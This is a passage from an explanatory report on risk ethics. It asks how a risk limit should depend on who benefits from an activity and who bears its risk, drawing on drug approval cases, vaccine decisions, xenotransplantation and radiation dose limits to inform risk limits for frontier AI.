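# Who benefits and who bears the risk: choosing risk limits for frontier AI

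## What does it mean for a risk limit to depend on who benefits?

A risk limit, or risk tolerance, is the highest probability of a stated harm that a regulator, a company or a society will accept. For example, a rule might allow a drug at most a 1 in 10,000 chance of killing the person who takes it. Medicine, nuclear power and the chemical industry have long experience of deciding how much danger to allow. Frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time, is newer, and part of what people fear from it is catastrophic risk, the chance of harm on the scale of mass death or worse, up to human extinction. Nobody has an accident record for harm of that kind on which to base a limit. A limit borrowed from an older field may not suit frontier AI, because it was set for a particular division of benefits and risks among people, and that division differs from field to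 field.

Take a patient with a painful chronic illness. A drug would bring her relief that she values at $5,000, and it has a 1 in 10,000 chance of killing her. Now take a man who lives beside a chemical plant. Over the same period the plant has a 1 in 10,000 chance of killing him through a leak, and it yields gains of $5,000. The owner, who lives in another town, takes $4,800 of this, and the neighbour gets $200 through lower local taxes. (The figures are inventions, chosen to keep the arithmetic easy.)

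The drug and the plant carry the same probability of death and the same total benefit, so if they should face different limits, there must be another reason. One possible reason is that the patient receives the whole benefit of the risk she takes, while the neighbour receives only a twenty-fifth of the benefit from the plant. The patient also chose the drug, whereas nobody asked the neighbour about the plant. This difference in consent is separate from the difference in who benefits, though the two are easy to confuse.

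### Taking a number from another field

A borrowed limit is a risk limit taken from one activity and applied to another. For example, a government might hold an AI developer to the same accident probability that it allows for a nuclear reactor. The reference class is the group of activities that the borrower considers similar enough to take the limit from. Reactors, dams and chemical plants form one reference class if the relevant similarity is that a large accident could reach the public. Prescription drugs form another, and may well have a different limit.

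Some philosophers of risk distrust borrowing risk limits from other fields. In *Seven Myths of Risk*, Sven Ove Hansson (2000) lists as a myth the idea that every sector of society should decide on risk reduction by the same standards. He argues that traffic safety is bound up with town planning, and workplace safety with labour law, so a single calculation across sectors ignores the concerns and decision procedures of each. This is a reason not to apply one field's limit to another mechanically. The limit can still serve as evidence if we ask which local conditions made it acceptable in its own field, including who benefits.

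Analysts often use the value of a statistical life (VSL) to compare a chance of death with a gain in money. The VSL is the amount of money people trade for small changes in their risk of death, scaled up to one expected death. If 100,000 people would each pay $100 to eliminate a 1 in 100,000 chance of dying, together they would pay $10 million to prevent one expected death, so the VSL is $10 million. At that value, a 1 in 10,000 chance of death counts as an expected harm of $1,000.

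The last step uses "risk" in two senses. A risk limit is a ceiling on a probability, but in much technical work "risk" means the probability multiplied by the severity of the outcome. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Risk* (2007) traces this usage to the *Reactor Safety Study*, a 1975 American report on nuclear power. The VSL links the two senses, but only for small probabilities. Someone who would accept $1,000 for a 1 in 10,000 chance of death would hardly accept $5 million for an even chance. The reference article *Risk Ethics* also notes that putting all harms on a money scale rests on value assumptions that several critics find hard to defend. The example uses the VSL only as a common unit, so that the same danger counts equally for the patient and the neighbour.

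### Risk bearers, beneficiaries and decision-makers

Hermansson and Hansson's model describes such cases using three roles. The risk bearer may suffer the harm, the beneficiary gains from the activity that creates the risk, and the decision-maker chooses whether the activity goes ahead. One person can hold several roles. *Agent-Centred Nuclear Safety Principles for Small Modular Reactors* (Widyatmanto and Hillerbrand, 2026) lists the model's seven questions. Three concern risk and benefit: how far the people at risk benefit from their exposure, whether the distribution is fair, and whether redistribution or compensation could make it less unfair. Another three concern the risk bearers' part in the decision: how far they decide on the exposure themselves, whether they have all the relevant information, and whether some of them, such as future generations, cannot be informed or included. The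 remaining question is whether the decision-maker benefits from other people's exposure.

*How to Perform an Ethical Risk Analysis (eRA)* (Hansson, 2018) sets out a procedure based on the roles. The analyst first identifies the people concerned and sorts them by role, then looks for ethically problematic combinations of roles. Finally, the analyst weighs risks against benefits for individuals and examines how both are distributed across the group.

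A person can hold one or more of the three roles in seven combinations. *Ethical Risk Analysis of L2 Rollups* (Ishmaev, Anceaume and colleagues, 2025) applies Hansson's procedure to services that bundle transactions for the Ethereum blockchain, and reports which combinations are troubling under that procedure. The table gives the paper's classification but replaces its examples with everyday ones.

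| Bears the risk | Benefits | Decides | Example | Classification in Ishmaev and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | An adult who climbs a mountain for pleasure | Not flagged |
| Yes | Yes | No | An unconscious patient whom surgeons operate on to save her life | Needs scrutiny |
| Yes | No | Yes | A passer-by who enters a burning house to save a stranger | Not flagged |
| Yes | No | No | A neighbour of a plant who gets nothing from it | **Ethically problematic** |
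| No | Yes | Yes | A plant owner who lives in another town | **Ethically problematic** |
| No | Yes | No | A distant customer who buys the plant's cheap goods | Needs scrutiny |
| No | No | Yes | A salaried official in the capital who licenses the plant | Not flagged |

The two problematic rows often describe parties to the same relationship. Someone who decides and profits without being exposed to the risk has a reason to take more of it than the people who bear it would want, and those who are only exposed have no way to stop it. In 86 percent of the 129 blockchain projects that Ishmaev and colleagues examined, the software contracts could be changed instantly, leaving users no time to withdraw their money first, while operators kept collecting fees. That figure shows how common the arrangement was but doesn't measure losses. Of the 32 incidents in their records, 19 were disruptions of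 the component that orders transactions, and few involved a harmful upgrade.

If the plant owner moves in next door to his plant, he is no longer in the problematic row, because he now shares the danger and has a reason to be careful. But his neighbour still bears the same chance of death for the same $200. The same distinction applies to a harm such as human extinction, which would kill the developers of a technology along with everyone else. Their exposure gives them a motive for caution, but it does not spread the gains.

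The table also doesn't show how much each person benefits. Strictly speaking, the neighbour with his $200 is a beneficiary, so he belongs in the same row as the unconscious patient. Ishmaev and colleagues face the same problem with users who save a little on one cheap transaction but expose their deposits to a small chance of a large loss. They place these users closer to the people who are merely exposed. A limit that depends on who benefits therefore has to take account of amounts as well as roles.

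### Two tests and the limits they give

The average test accepts a risk if total benefits exceed total expected harm, whoever receives them. Hansson calls this the weighing principle and counts it among his myths about risk. His example is a polluting factory in Sweden whose economic benefits to the whole population outweigh its total health risks, although nearby residents bear all the health risks and receive a much smaller share of the benefits. The person-by-person test accepts a risk only if each exposed person can expect to gain more than they risk.

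The two tests agree for the patient. She gains $5,000 against an expected harm of $1,000, and because she is the only person involved, her net gain of $4,000 is also the total.

The two tests give different results for the plant. The owner gains $4,800 and risks nothing. The neighbour gains $200 and bears an expected harm of $1,000, which leaves him $800 worse off. The net gain is again $4,000, so the plant passes the average test by the same margin as the drug. It fails the person-by-person test because the only person exposed to the risk loses.

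The disagreement turns into a difference in limits if one asks how high the probability of death could go before each test says no. Under the average test the break-even point is the total benefit divided by the VSL:

$5,000 ÷ $10,000,000 = 1 in 2,000.

That holds for the drug and the plant alike. The person-by-person test uses the exposed person's own benefit. For the patient this is still $5,000, and her limit stays at 1 in 2,000. For the neighbour it is

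$200 ÷ $10,000,000 = 1 in 50,000.

The plant's limit is now 25 times stricter than the drug's entirely because of the neighbour's share of the benefit, which makes this the simplest case of a risk limit that depends on who benefits.

If both tests value harms and benefits in the same way, the person-by-person test is always at least as strict as the other. When every exposed person gains more than they risk, their combined net benefit is positive, and benefits to unexposed people can only add to it. (Any other burdens the activity imposes, such as taxes, would need to be counted separately.) Whether the stricter test is the right one is a separate, moral question.

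Official principles do not always make clear which test applies. Under the safety principles of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the intergovernmental body for nuclear energy, facilities that create radiation risks "must yield an overall benefit". On its face, this is the average test. A separate principle says that no individual may bear an unacceptable risk of harm, which caps each person's risk but does not require that the person gain anything. Widyatmanto and Hillerbrand propose rewording the benefit principle so that the benefit, in money or in kind, goes to the people at risk near the facility. Their version is closer to the person-by-person test but still falls short of it, because the neighbours' benefit need not exceed their risk.

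The person-by-person test would bring ordinary life to a halt if it applied to every single act. A stranger who drives down my street puts me in a little danger and gives me nothing, so his trip would fail. Hansson's criterion avoids this by judging systems of risk-taking. As quoted in *Gain-of-Function Research*, an ethical analysis of a contested kind of laboratory research, it permits exposing someone to a risk when the exposure belongs to an "equitable system for risk-taking that works to the advantage of the individual" at risk. I may drive down the stranger's street too, and we both gain more than we lose. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy extends the idea to exchanges of different kinds of risk and benefit, which a complex society needs.

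With this repair, the verdict depends on how large a system is assessed. Assessed alone, the plant fails the test for the neighbour. A defender of the plant could reply that the neighbour also benefits from the products of a hundred other plants whose dangers fall on other people. That may be correct, but the defender has to show it for this particular man, using his actual exposures and gains. Pointing to the wealth of industrial society in general just applies the average test again.

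### Mismatch, choice and scale

A benefit-risk mismatch occurs when the people who bear the risk receive little or none of the benefit. The neighbour's case is a clear example. It is also a case of unchosen exposure, but either can occur without the other. The passer-by who runs into the burning house chose the danger freely, even though the benefit goes entirely to someone else. The unconscious patient receives all the benefit of an operation she did not choose. Hermansson and Hansson therefore ask separate questions about the risk bearers' benefit and their say in the decision.

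People can have more or less choice about a risk. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes risks that people take voluntarily, risks that others impose on someone who accepts them, and risks that others impose on someone who does not. The last kind can be objectionable even when the people exposed to it benefit generously. *Dominating Risk Impositions* discusses residents of neighbourhoods where companies test driverless cars, and observes that no procedure or law requires anyone to consult them. It objects to the power that companies and officials have to decide which risks the residents will live with. Giving each resident a large share of the profits would remove the mismatch between who benefits and who bears the risk, but companies and officials would still have that power.

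Comparing fields is complicated because benefit and consent often occur together. A patient typically chooses the treatment and gains from it, while a plant's neighbour typically does neither. If the limits for drugs are looser than the limits for plants, we can't tell from the gap alone how much of it is due to benefit and how much to consent. Cases where only one is present, such as treatment without consent or volunteering for the sake of others, are better evidence.

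Suppose the plant becomes ten times as productive and yields $50,000, while the neighbour still receives $200. The average test now allows a probability of death of 1 in 200. The neighbour's own limit is still 1 in 50,000, so the two limits now differ by a factor of 250 instead of 25. Someone who claims that a technology will bring enormous gains therefore has to say how much of the gain reaches the people in danger before the claim can answer a complaint about mismatch.

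Mismatch also does not depend on how large the harm is. An airliner crash can kill hundreds of people, most of whom were travelling for their own purposes, whereas the leak at the plant would kill one man who had almost nothing to gain. There may be good reasons to be especially strict about large disasters. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares a 1 in 1,000 chance that one person dies with a 1 in 100,000 chance that fifty people die. The second option has half the expected deaths (0.0005 against 0.001), but a cautious person might reasonably prefer the first. That preference is about the scale of the harm, and it would make sense even if all fifty people shared equally in the benefit.

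The distinction matters in practice when someone borrows a limit from another field. A limit taken from nuclear power may already be low because an accident could kill many people, or because the neighbours never agreed to the reactor. Anyone who applies it to frontier AI and then tightens it for the mismatch between who benefits and who bears the risk needs to know which of these considerations it already reflects, or they may count the same reason twice.

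## How does medicine weigh harm when the patient benefits, and when someone else does?

In medicine, the person who bears a risk is usually the person who benefits from taking it. Vaccines that protect other people are an exception, so we can use cases like these to see whether regulators allow less risk when someone else benefits. Unlike the patient with the $5,000 drug, who knew her benefit and risk exactly, regulators must decide for thousands of patients at once from incomplete evidence.

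### How American regulators assess a new drug

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides which medicines companies may sell in the United States. The law requires a drug to be safe and effective. Every drug can have side effects, so the FDA's *Benefit-Risk Assessment for New Drug and Biological Products* (2023), a guidance document for companies, treats a drug as safe if its benefits outweigh its risks.

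Reviewers first consider how severe the condition is, how it progresses and how it affects patients' lives. They then look at how well existing treatments work and which patients they don't help. Next, they use the drug's trials to estimate how large its benefit is, how long it lasts and whether some patients gain much more than others. For the last topic, risk, they consider how severe and frequent the side effects are, whether patients recover from them, and whether doctors can predict them or catch them early. They also consider what the agency could do to manage the risk, such as requiring a prominent warning, restricting distribution or ordering further studies. They record the evidence, its uncertainties and their conclusions for each topic, then weigh everything together.

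This procedure has no numerical limit, so it offers no maximum probability of death that could be applied to frontier AI. The FDA describes it as structured and qualitative, and judges each use of each drug separately. The FDA accepts more risk, and more uncertainty about the risk, when a disease is serious and patients have no good alternative. It accepts less when safer treatments exist, or when a medicine is preventive and the people taking it may be healthy.

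The FDA judges the intended patients as a group. Even if some of them want a drug badly enough to accept its dangers, the FDA will refuse it if it expects more harm than good overall and nobody can identify the patients who would benefit. This resembles the average test, except that everyone in the group both bears the risk and may benefit. If doctors cannot tell the patients apart, each patient faces the same odds as far as anyone knows, so the average test and the person-by-person test give the same result. The results differ once a blood test or a patient's age shows that some people have better odds than others. The FDA can then approve the drug only for the people with better odds, and the two tests agree again.

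Narrowing a drug's approved use cannot account for differences in what patients want. Someone who dreads disability more than death may reasonably want a drug that the FDA rejects to protect patients who feel otherwise.

### Natalizumab

Natalizumab, sold as Tysabri, treats relapsing multiple sclerosis, a disease of the brain and spinal cord that often disables young adults. The FDA approved it in November 2004. In the main trial, the drug cut the risk of worsening disability by 42 to 54 percent and the yearly relapse rate by two-thirds, according to the Multiple Sclerosis Association of America's page *Tysabri® (natalizumab)*.

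The manufacturer withdrew the drug three months after approval. Three patients in its trials had developed progressive multifocal leukoencephalopathy (PML), a serious viral infection of the brain, and the FDA put the trials on hold, according to the FDA's *Questions and Answers on Natalizumab*. California Healthline's *FDA Approves Restricted Return of Tysabri* reports that two of the three died.

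The FDA let a trial resume in February 2006. In March its advisory committee voted unanimously for the drug's return, and on 5 June the agency allowed sales again. The FDA's *Natalizumab* (2006) sets out the conditions. Patients were to take the drug alone, because nobody knew enough about how other drugs that act on the immune system might change the risk. It was meant for people who had not responded to other treatments or could not tolerate them. Doctors had to explain the danger of PML and get the patient's written acknowledgement of it. The agency and the manufacturer developed a special prescribing programme for this purpose, which Katz, of the FDA's neurology division, describes in a presentation.

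The FDA introduced its formal framework several years later, but the same topics explain the decision. The drug's measured effect on the disease was as large in 2005 as in 2006, but the group of patients and the alternative they faced had changed. Patients whom every other drug had failed faced a choice between a small chance of a brain infection and the steady progress of the disease. According to California Healthline, natalizumab was about twice as effective as the available medicines at preventing recurrences.

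The danger remained even when patients took the drug alone. In a later alert, the FDA reported two new cases in Europe, both in patients treated for more than a year. By then about 39,000 people had received the drug worldwide, 12,000 of them for at least a year. That is 1 case per 6,000 people treated for at least a year, but it was an early count, and the risk grows with longer treatment.

Later research found that the risk varies widely between patients. *New Algorithms Improving PML Risk Stratification in MS Patients Treated With Natalizumab* followed 1,307 patients at 36 European university hospitals for a median of 3.28 years of treatment, and 35 of them developed PML. Patients at specialist hospitals may not be typical, so this proportion is a poor guide to the rate among all users. The two best predictors before treatment were the level of antibodies to the virus that causes PML and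 the patient's relapse rate. The risk was 1 in 50 for patients with many antibodies and few relapses, at least 66 times the risk for patients with few antibodies and frequent relapses, which was below 1 in 3,300.

About 20 percent of people with PML die and 40 percent of the survivors are left with serious disability, according to *Risk Acceptance in Multiple Sclerosis Patients on Natalizumab Treatment*. The patient at the highest risk, with a 2 percent chance of PML, therefore has a 1 in 250 chance of dying from it (0.02 × 0.2) and about a 1 in 100 chance of death or serious disability.

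In its guidance, the FDA asks whether the patients most likely to be harmed are also the most likely to benefit. For natalizumab, the reverse may be true. A patient with frequent relapses has more relapses to prevent, yet belonged to the lower-risk group. The drug may therefore easily pass the person-by-person test for her but fail it for a patient with the same diagnosis who has high antibody levels and mild disease.

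### How much risk patients accept

The FDA gives weight to patients' own views of what a benefit is worth. *Crohn's Disease Patients' Risk-Benefit Preferences* (Johnson, Özdemir and colleagues, 2007) reports a survey that measured those views among people with Crohn's disease, a chronic inflammation of the bowel. Patients chose repeatedly between hypothetical treatments that differed in their effect on daily symptoms and complications, the time between flare-ups, the need for steroids, and the yearly risk of three side effects: PML, serious infection and lymphoma (a cancer).

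From many such choices the researchers could estimate how much weight patients gave to each feature. They then calculated the maximum acceptable risk, which is the added risk that would exactly cancel a given benefit. Suppose that a move from severe symptoms to remission is worth 15 points to the average patient, and that each extra 0.1 percentage points of yearly risk costs 2 points. The maximum acceptable risk is then 15 ÷ 2 × 0.1 = 0.75 percent a year. (The points are invented, but the method works this way.)

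Patients accepted more risk when they had more to gain. They accepted estimated risks of between 0.69 and 0.81 percent a year, or about 1 in 145 to 1 in 123, to move from severe symptoms to remission, and between 0.39 and 0.55 percent to move from moderate symptoms to remission. The side effects and the state of health they hoped to reach were the same in both cases.

*Benefit-Risk Trade-offs and Patient Preferences for Therapy Selection in Ulcerative Colitis* found the same tendency in a survey on another bowel disease. Patients accepted an added cancer risk of 0.7 percent for a treatment that raised the chance of lasting remission from 20 to 40 percent, and 1.5 percent for one that raised it to 60 percent. The statistical method probably explains part of this doubling. For every side effect, the survey reported the same acceptable risk for the step from 20 to 40 percent as for the step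 from 40 to 60 percent, as one would expect if the model assumed a straight line.

In the same survey, patients said they would accept a 0.2 percent (1 in 500) chance of cancer to take the drug as a pill instead of through a drip. This result is harder to believe. Repeated hospital infusions may be that unpleasant, but people may also treat a small hypothetical risk more lightly than a real one.

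When a parent decides on treatment for a sick child, the child bears the risk and receives the benefit but does not make the choice. *Are Adult Patients More Tolerant of Treatment Risks Than Parents* (Johnson, Özdemir and colleagues, 2009) compared 345 adult patients with 150 parents of children with Crohn's disease. The parents accepted about as much risk for their children as the patients did for themselves. This suggests that benefit to the person at risk can justify a fairly high limit even when someone else chooses. The finding is weak evidence about decisions by strangers, because parents have strong reasons of their own to protect the child.

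Doctors are more like strangers to a patient than parents are. *Patients', Parents', and Physicians' Risk-Benefit Trade-off Preferences for Crohn's Disease Treatments*, a 2007 conference abstract by Johnson, Ozdemir and colleagues, compared the views of 342 patients and 105 parents with those of 315 specialists. For a middle-aged patient, the specialists accepted a yearly risk of death or disability from PML of between 0.16 and 0.76 percent, depending on the benefit. For most benefits, this was close to what the patients accepted. The specialists accepted less risk for young patients and more for the elderly. In this analysis, parents accepted somewhat more risk than adult patients did to relieve severe symptoms, and somewhat less to relieve moderate ones.

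Two of the abstract's contributors worked for Elan, one of the two companies behind natalizumab, and both also co-wrote the 2007 paper. High estimates would have helped the company's case. That is a reason to want independent estimates, though it does not make these ones wrong.

An average can also hide much disagreement. *Beware the Law of Averages*, another study of people with Crohn's disease, warns that average risk tolerance can be misleading for many patients. In *Patient preferences in the benefit–risk assessment of atopic dermatitis treatments in China*, a survey of people with eczema, only 30 to 40 percent accepted a rare but serious side effect such as cancer. A limit set at the average would have exposed most respondents to more risk than they wanted, unless each could refuse the drug.

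### RotaShield and healthy infants

Vaccines go mostly to people who are well. In August 1998 the United States approved RotaShield, the first vaccine against rotavirus, which causes severe diarrhoea and dehydration in small children. Within a year doctors had reported 15 cases of vaccinated infants with intussusception, a blockage in which the bowel folds in on itself. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) recommended pausing use of the vaccine in July 1999 and began two investigations.

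The CDC's *Rotavirus Vaccine (RotaShield®) and Intussusception* reports that an infant's risk of intussusception was 20 to 30 times the normal level in the two weeks after the first dose. Because the condition is rare, that meant only one or two additional cases per 10,000 vaccinated infants, and with prompt treatment almost all patients recover fully. In October 1999 the government's vaccine advisers withdrew their recommendation and the manufacturer took RotaShield off the market.

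The harm was rarer and milder than the brain infection that some natalizumab patients risk. Part of the explanation is that a healthy infant has less to gain than an adult with a disabling disease, but judging by the numbers, that does not seem to be the whole explanation.

Rotavirus caused 20 to 40 deaths and more than 50,000 hospital stays a year among American children, according to the CDC's *Withdrawal of Rotavirus Vaccine Recommendation*, and in trials the RotaShield vaccine prevented almost all of the hospital stays. With about 4 million births a year, vaccinating every infant would have caused roughly 400 to 800 bowel obstructions a year and prevented tens of thousands of hospital stays. Vaccination gave each infant about a 1 in 80 chance of avoiding a hospital stay and a 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 5,000 chance of an obstruction. RotaShield therefore passes both the average test and the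 person-by-person test, unless an obstruction is dozens of times worse than a hospital stay for dehydration.

The CDC attributes the decision to the seriousness of the side effect and to the belief that families and doctors could prevent most severe complications of rotavirus with oral rehydration (fluids and salts by mouth). In the FDA's terms, the second reason is about existing treatments. It is less persuasive because the 50,000 hospital stays occurred in a country where oral rehydration was already available. The officials seem to have given more weight to an illness the vaccine causes than to a similar illness it could have prevented. So when regulators are stricter about a preventive medicine than about a treatment, some of the strictness may be unrelated to who benefits.

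RotaShield offers one clean comparison, because the same vaccine could bring a larger benefit in other countries. The American advisers noted that their decision might not suit countries where rotavirus did more damage. Infection Control Today reports an estimate that the virus killed more than half a million children under five each year in developing countries. A vaccinated infant there would have faced a similar risk for a far greater chance of being saved from death, so a higher limit would have been reasonable.

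### The AstraZeneca vaccine and the under-30s

American infants bore RotaShield's risk mainly for their own protection. Covid-19 vaccines were different, because young adults rarely became seriously ill but could infect people who would. By spring 2021, British regulators had linked the AstraZeneca vaccine to a very rare kind of blood clot that seemed more common in younger people.

The Winton Centre for Risk and Evidence Communication at Cambridge published *Communicating the potential benefits and harms of the Astra-Zeneca COVID-19 vaccine* on 7 April 2021. It estimated how many intensive care admissions the vaccine would prevent over 16 weeks and how many serious clots it would cause. The low, medium and high levels correspond roughly to infection rates in Britain in March 2021, in February 2021 and at the height of the second wave. All figures are per 100,000 people.

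| Age | Serious clots caused | Intensive care admissions prevented, low exposure | Medium exposure | High exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20–29 | 1.1 | 0.8 | 2.2 | 6.9 |
| 30–39 | 0.8 | 2.7 | 8.0 | 24.9 |
| 40–49 | 0.5 | 5.7 | 16.7 | 51.5 |
| 50–59 | 0.4 | 10.5 | 31.0 | 95.6 |
| 60–69 | 0.2 | 14.1 | 41.3 | 127.7 |

At low exposure, the vaccine still prevented about 70 admissions for every clot it caused among people in their sixties, but among people in their twenties it caused slightly more clots than it prevented admissions. At February's infection rate, it prevented two admissions for every clot in that younger group. So the acceptable risk depended on the month as well as on age, because the benefit rose and fell with the epidemic.

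These figures cover only part of the benefit. The Winton Centre for Risk and Evidence Communication points out that they leave out milder hospital cases, long Covid and protection for other people, and that the benefit continues after 16 weeks while the risk of a clot comes only at vaccination. The centre marked the figures as out of date once infections fell and new data on clots arrived.

On the same day, the Joint Committee on Vaccination and Immunisation, which advises the British government, said it preferred a vaccine other than AstraZeneca's for healthy people under 30, if one was available (JCVI, 2021). It extended this advice to young health workers, carers and people living with someone whose immune system was weak, some of whom had been given priority so that they would not infect others. Young people who wanted earlier protection could still choose AstraZeneca's vaccine.

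The committee's advice is weak evidence that it refused to let young people take a risk for the sake of the old, because other vaccines were available. The Pfizer-BioNTech and Moderna vaccines showed no sign of the clotting problem, and a young nurse could protect her patients with either one. For other people, the only added benefit of her taking the AstraZeneca vaccine was that she might get it sooner. We can't tell from the advice what the committee would have said if AstraZeneca's vaccine had been the only one.

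We can estimate from the table how long someone could wait for the other vaccine before waiting became more dangerous than taking AstraZeneca. This assumes that the benefit builds up evenly over the 16 weeks, that the two vaccines work equally well, and that a clot is as bad as an admission to intensive care. For a person in her twenties, the break-even point was 22 weeks at low exposure (1.1 ÷ 0.8 × 16), 8 weeks at medium exposure, and between 2 and 3 weeks at high exposure. For someone in her thirties, it was less than 5 weeks even at low exposure.

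Later that month, the European Medicines Agency (EMA) stated in *AstraZeneca's COVID-19 vaccine* (2021) that the vaccine's benefits outweighed its risks for adults of every age. This does not strictly contradict the British advice, because the EMA was judging whether the vaccine did more good than harm, while the British committee was also choosing between vaccines for a particular age group.

### When the benefit goes to someone else

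Contraception for men separates benefit and risk more sharply. In *Efficacy and Safety of an Injectable Combination Hormonal Contraceptive for Men*, Behre and colleagues (2016) gave healthy men hormone injections that suppress sperm production, and the couples relied on the injections to avoid pregnancy. Few of the women became pregnant. The men reported acne, injection pain and mood disorders, and the researchers stopped the injections early on the recommendation of an outside safety committee.

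A woman who takes a contraceptive pill accepts its side effects partly to avoid the medical dangers of pregnancy, which a man does not face. If regulators count only each person's own health, almost any side effect of a male contraceptive seems unacceptable. But the man also avoids unwanted fatherhood, and most of the men in the trial said they would use the method. Whether there is a benefit-risk mismatch depends on whether "benefit" means health or anything the person values. Couples can also share the burden of contraception over the years, which resembles the fair exchanges of risk that Hansson allows.

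The end of the trial is weak evidence about whether medicine tolerates less harm when someone other than the patient benefits. Mood disorders were frequent, and a safety committee might have stopped a trial of any drug that caused them so often in healthy volunteers, even if the volunteers themselves benefited.

Some research on children benefits only strangers. Relias Media's *IRBs Determine Acceptable Risk for Pediatric Studies* describes a survey that included a hypothetical trial with serious risks, such as a 1 percent chance of death for children who already had a short life expectancy. The trial might lead to treatments that would extend future patients' lives. About half of the respondents supported such research, but only a quarter would have enrolled their own child.

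Many of these respondents seem to have applied something like the average test to other people's children and the person-by-person test to their own. The parents in the Crohn's surveys, by contrast, accepted yearly risks of serious harm not far below 1 percent when the treatment would relieve their own child's severe symptoms. The gap is in the direction one would expect, but it does not measure the effect of mismatch because the illnesses and questions were different.

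### Animal organs and the risk of a new infection

Drug regulators sometimes have to consider effects on people other than the patient. For opioid painkillers, the FDA considers misuse and overdose by others as well as by patients, and for drugs that treat or prevent infectious diseases, it considers transmission. Regulators can't decide these cases on the patient's willingness to accept a risk alone.

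Xenotransplantation, the transplanting of animal organs into people, is an extreme example. A patient with a failing kidney might gain years of life from a pig's kidney. But doctors have to suppress the patient's immune system so that the body does not reject the organ, and a pig virus might adapt to humans inside that patient and then spread to people who gained nothing. Nobody knew how likely this was. *Uncertainty in Xenotransplantation* (Bach et al., 1998) argued that a patient's consent could not authorise a risk to the whole public, and called for a moratorium on these transplants until the public had debated whether to accept the danger.

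An invented calculation shows how far apart the two limits could be. Suppose that a bystander has a 1 in 1,000 chance of needing a pig organ some day, and that it would give him 5 extra years. His expected gain from the technology is 0.005 years, or about two days. If he stands to lose 40 years in a fatal epidemic, he breaks even at a probability of

0.005 ÷ 40 = 1 in 8,000.

A patient with kidney failure might accept a 1 in 10 chance of dying from the operation, but we can't infer from that how much risk a bystander should accept. A transplant programme therefore has to meet two risk limits, one for the patient and one for the bystander.

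Trials of kidneys from gene-edited pigs were under way in the United States in 2025 and 2026. The companies supplying the kidneys breed the pigs in closed facilities and screen them for infections. One of them, eGenesis, also inactivates viruses in the pigs' own DNA, which breeding in closed facilities cannot remove. Recipients agree to lifelong monitoring so doctors can notice an infection before it spreads.

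These safeguards make an epidemic less likely and place part of the burden on the person who benefits. A volunteer in an ordinary drug trial may leave at any time, but if a transplant recipient stops attending check-ups, the people around him lose some of their protection. The safeguards do less to meet the demand for public consent. Regulators approve the trials on the public's behalf, and the patient's neighbours, like the man beside the chemical plant, have no right to refuse.

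### How far the contrast holds

Even in ordinary drug treatment, patients are not the only people who gain. Like the plant owner in another town, Biogen and Elan stood to earn a great deal from natalizumab without risking a brain infection themselves. But unlike the owner, they could not decide alone, because the FDA could refuse to let them sell the drug and each patient could refuse to take it. Being able to refuse protects patients even when the regulator misjudges the drug's benefits and risks for the average patient. Infants and people who might catch a pig virus do not have that protection.

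Strict limits can harm patients by delaying treatment, which makes it harder to call them the cautious choice. Natalizumab was off the market for about 16 months, even for people whom other drugs had failed and who would gladly have accepted the risk. Some of them presumably had relapses that the drug would have prevented. Unlike side effects, which are reported for particular patients, disability caused by the lack of a drug can't be traced to anyone in particular.

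In most drug decisions, people with the same illness suffer side effects if the FDA is too lax and the disease itself if it is too strict. A regulator can therefore look for the limit that leaves these patients best off, without first deciding whose interests matter more. Xenotransplantation is different because a lax limit endangers the public, while a strict one deprives people with kidney failure of a chance at a transplant. Someone has to decide how much one group may lose for the sake of the other. A limit taken from ordinary drug approval can't settle that, because the regulators who set it seldom had to make that choice.

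## Do radiation and industrial safety limits differ by who benefits?

Drug regulators judge each medicine separately and set no maximum probability of death. Regulators of radiation, factories, rockets and ships do set numerical limits, often several for one hazard, depending on who is exposed. People exposed to the same hazard are easier to compare than people exposed to different ones, such as a drug and a chemical plant. If a worker may receive twenty times as much radiation as someone living near the site, the reason must lie in the people and their circumstances.

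### Radiation limits for patients, workers and the public

The International Commission on Radiological Protection (ICRP) is an independent body whose recommendations shape radiation law in most countries. It measures doses in millisieverts (mSv), a unit that accounts for the type of radiation and the organs it reaches. Its main recommendations, from 2007, limit a worker's dose to 20 mSv a year, averaged over five years, with at most 50 mSv in any single year. The limit for a member of the public is 1 mSv a year. These limits exclude natural background radiation.

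Comparing these dose limits with limits in other fields requires converting them to probabilities. For planning purposes, the ICRP assumes that cancer risk rises in proportion to dose, even at low doses, and uses a fatal cancer risk of about 5 percent per 1,000 mSv. On that assumption, a worker who received the full 20 mSv in one year would add 1 in 1,000 to her lifetime chance of dying of cancer (0.02 × 0.05). A member of the public who received 1 mSv would add 1 in 20,000. Most people receive much less than their limit.

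Patients have no dose limit because, according to the ICRP, a limit might make diagnosis or treatment less effective and so do more harm than good. Doctors must instead justify each procedure and keep the dose no higher than its purpose requires. For X-rays and scans, hospitals compare their usual doses with a reference level and review their methods if the doses are unusually high. Radiotherapy is meant to damage cells, so any limit low enough to protect a healthy person would rule it out.

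The ICRP refers openly to benefit when it advises on planning limits for a single source of radiation, such as one power station. It sorts these into three bands:

| Band (mSv, usually per year) | Who benefits, or why the dose is hard to avoid | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 or less | The exposed people gain little or nothing themselves, but society gains | People living near a nuclear plant |
| More than 1, up to 20 | The exposed people usually gain from the situation, though not necessarily from the radiation | Workers; people caring for a patient treated with radioactive medicine |
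| More than 20, up to 100 | Nobody can control the source, or reducing the dose would be too disruptive | The public during a radiation emergency |

This is close to an official statement that a benefit-risk mismatch calls for a stricter limit. But the bands differ in other ways too. In the lowest band, people may get general information but no training, and inspectors check the surroundings instead of each person. In the middle band, people in planned situations get training and individual monitoring. The middle band also covers radon, a natural radioactive gas that seeps into houses, for which the ICRP allows reference levels of up to 10 mSv a year. A family that may receive only 1 mSv a year from the power station may receive ten times as much from radon at home. The family's benefit from its house could explain the difference, but it seems at least as important that nobody put the radon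 there and that removing it can be expensive.

The ICRP requires a new source of radiation to bring enough net benefit "to the exposed individuals or to society", and says this need not mean a benefit to each individual. This is the average test, and planning limits then restrict how much any one person can lose. The ICRP introduced these limits in 1990 because benefits and harms are unlikely to fall on the same people, and a calculation of the total could leave a few people with much more than their share of the radiation.

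### Cases that separate benefit from consent

Radiation rules also cover people who consent to a dose without benefiting from it, or who benefit without consenting.

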